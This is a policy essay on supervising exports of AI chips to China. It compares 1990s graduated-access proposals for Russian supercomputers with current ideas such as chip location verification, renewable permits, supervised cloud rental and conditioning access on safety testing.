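In their 1994 paper, Goodman and colleagues distinguished "hard" controls, which prevent misuse by restricting access, from "soft" controls, which only detect it. They argued that a buyer under complete control never gets a chance to show good faith, so they proposed making supervision more useful by widening access in steps.

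In one example, Russian scientists would first adapt their programs to a Western parallel computer during visits abroad. A small version of the machine would then go to Russia under joint supervision. After each year without a violation, the Russians would get more processors, memory or software. Early projects would be in fields far from weapons, such as drug design and astronomy. As trust grew, the supplier would relax the hard controls first and keep the soft ones longer, perhaps having the computer send its logs abroad by satellite.

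The paper acknowledged that logs can show which programs ran, for how long and with what resources, but not necessarily what problem they were solving. It also acknowledged that Russia's government had lost much of its ability to enforce an agreement.

Ivan Sofronov, one of the paper's Russian co-authors, headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary later admitted selling computers to that laboratory illegally. The laboratory got them without accepting any supervision, whoever arranged the purchase. A buyer has little reason to spend several years earning access if it can get the same computers through a dealer.

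### Supervising AI chips

Several current proposals for AI chips resemble ideas from the 1990s. By 1994 American engineers were developing "black box" recorders for workstations, and operating systems that would run only approved programs or would stop working unless the manufacturer renewed them. In 1996 RAND researchers described electronic tags that could report the position of exported equipment by satellite. None of the computer safeguards had yet proved cheap, sensitive and hard to evade.

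A chip can show that it is within a certain distance of a server whose location is known. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the answer within eight milliseconds of sending the number, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. The owner cannot make the answer arrive sooner, so a distant chip cannot pass for a near one unless someone has copied its key. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested or the owner may have delayed the answer. The method also doesn't show what the chip is computing or for whom.

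A government could license a sale only if the buyer agreed to safety conditions, such as testing its AI models for dangerous abilities or letting outsiders inspect its largest training runs. A stricter version would use chips that need a new digital permit every few months. The permits would give the supplier the same kind of control as the Cray's spare parts did, but the supplier would not have to wait for a part to fail. The permit system would also be a target for hackers, and few governments would want a rival to be able to switch off their data centres.

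With supervised cloud access, the supplier keeps the chips and rents out time on them. It knows how many chips a customer is using and can cut the customer off at once, which Cray could never do. It usually can't see what the customer is training, but the number of chips and the length of a run give a good idea of the scale. The Korea Economic Institute of America (2026) argues that export controls from CoCom onwards assumed that strategic technology physically crosses borders, which clashes with the needs of AI governance. A customer can use a rented chip from another country without the chip being moved.

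If governments agreed to limit the largest training runs, inspectors verifying the agreement would need to know how many chips each country had and where they were. Sales records would give them a starting point for imported chips, but for chips made domestically they would have to rely on access to factories or on estimates.

Refusals make a country's computing power harder to estimate accurately, even if they keep the total down, because they encourage both domestic production and smuggling. In ChinaTalk's estimates of China's computing power, the gap between the low and high figures is 175,000 H100-equivalents for legally imported chips, 540,000 for Chinese-made chips and more than 1.1 million for smuggled ones. Refusals can also reduce voluntary disclosure, as when China stopped submitting its fastest supercomputers to the TOP500.

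On the same estimates, chips rented abroad make up a little over a third of China's computing power, and they are the part that foreign operators can monitor directly and switch off. If officials refuse nearly all the licences that large rentals have needed since November 2026, China will lose the computing that is easiest to supervise. Officials could instead approve some rentals with conditions on logging and safety testing, much as their predecessors did with Cray supercomputers.

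### American bills and Chinese suspicions

Some members of Congress want location checks mainly to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to mandate these checks on exported AI chips within 180 days of enactment. It would also require sellers to report chips that had been diverted. In January 2026 the House passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring rented computing under export control law. Neither bill, as introduced, made access to chips depend on how safely the buyer developed AI.

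China objected before any such requirement existed. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20, citing calls in Congress for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or remote off switches. In December 2025 it said it had built software that could help verify a chip's location, but it let customers choose whether to install it.

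The Chinese complaint may have been partly tactical, since Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. But China had seen the United States cut off Huawei and NUDT, so it had good reason to worry about a chip that could be switched off remotely. Even the much milder conditions that India accepted, guards and logs on a single weather computer, caused years of resentment. China might accept open, limited checks where it would reject hidden or far-reaching ones, but they would give the supplier less leverage.

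### Sell, refuse or bargain?

The case for selling chips to keep leverage is strong for chips that China cannot yet make. But leverage weakens with use, because every threat to cut off supplies gives the buyer another reason to find a substitute, and a supplier that never makes a threat may gain nothing from its leverage. Sales also give the buyer computing power immediately, while any safety benefit comes later and is uncertain. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of H200 chips suggests that it already considers dependence a serious problem.

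Others favor refusing exports while the American lead in AI lasts and using that time to make AI safer. Refusing requires neither inspectors nor trust in the buyer. But the lead is only seven or eight months, and the controls account for only part of it. The extra time improves safety only if American companies use it for safety work or slow down, and the export rules require neither. If the companies use the lead to develop more powerful models sooner, the refusal may gain no time.

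The remaining option is to offer access in return for verified commitments, as the American and Russian researchers proposed in the 1990s. A Chinese laboratory might rent a modest number of advanced chips under supervision, and get more each year if it tested its models as agreed. Of the three approaches, only this one makes access to chips conditional on safety. It is also the hardest to carry out. Nobody can tell a model's purpose from a usage log, just as inspectors could not recognise a warhead calculation. The supplier would also have to keep its promises, and a laboratory that accepted inspectors could not be confident that the chips would keep coming, because the United States changed its policy on the H20 and H200 three times in nine months.

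A reasonable test would begin with rented chips outside China, because the operator could end the arrangement within minutes if it failed. The test would use little computing power and show whether any Chinese developer valued access enough to accept conditions.

The United States has not obtained a safety commitment of this kind in its best-known chip deals with China. It traded H20 sales for easier access to critical minerals, and its main conditions on the H200 concern the chips and the security of the buyer's operations, rather than the safety of the models trained on the chips.

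The nearest example comes from the United Arab Emirates. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that had been removing Chinese equipment from its systems under American pressure. The companies signed a binding agreement on security and "responsible AI", which they worked out in consultation with both governments. The announcement gave few details of what G42 had to do about safety. G42 had no domestic chip industry to turn to, so its bargaining position was much weaker than Alibaba's or Huawei's.
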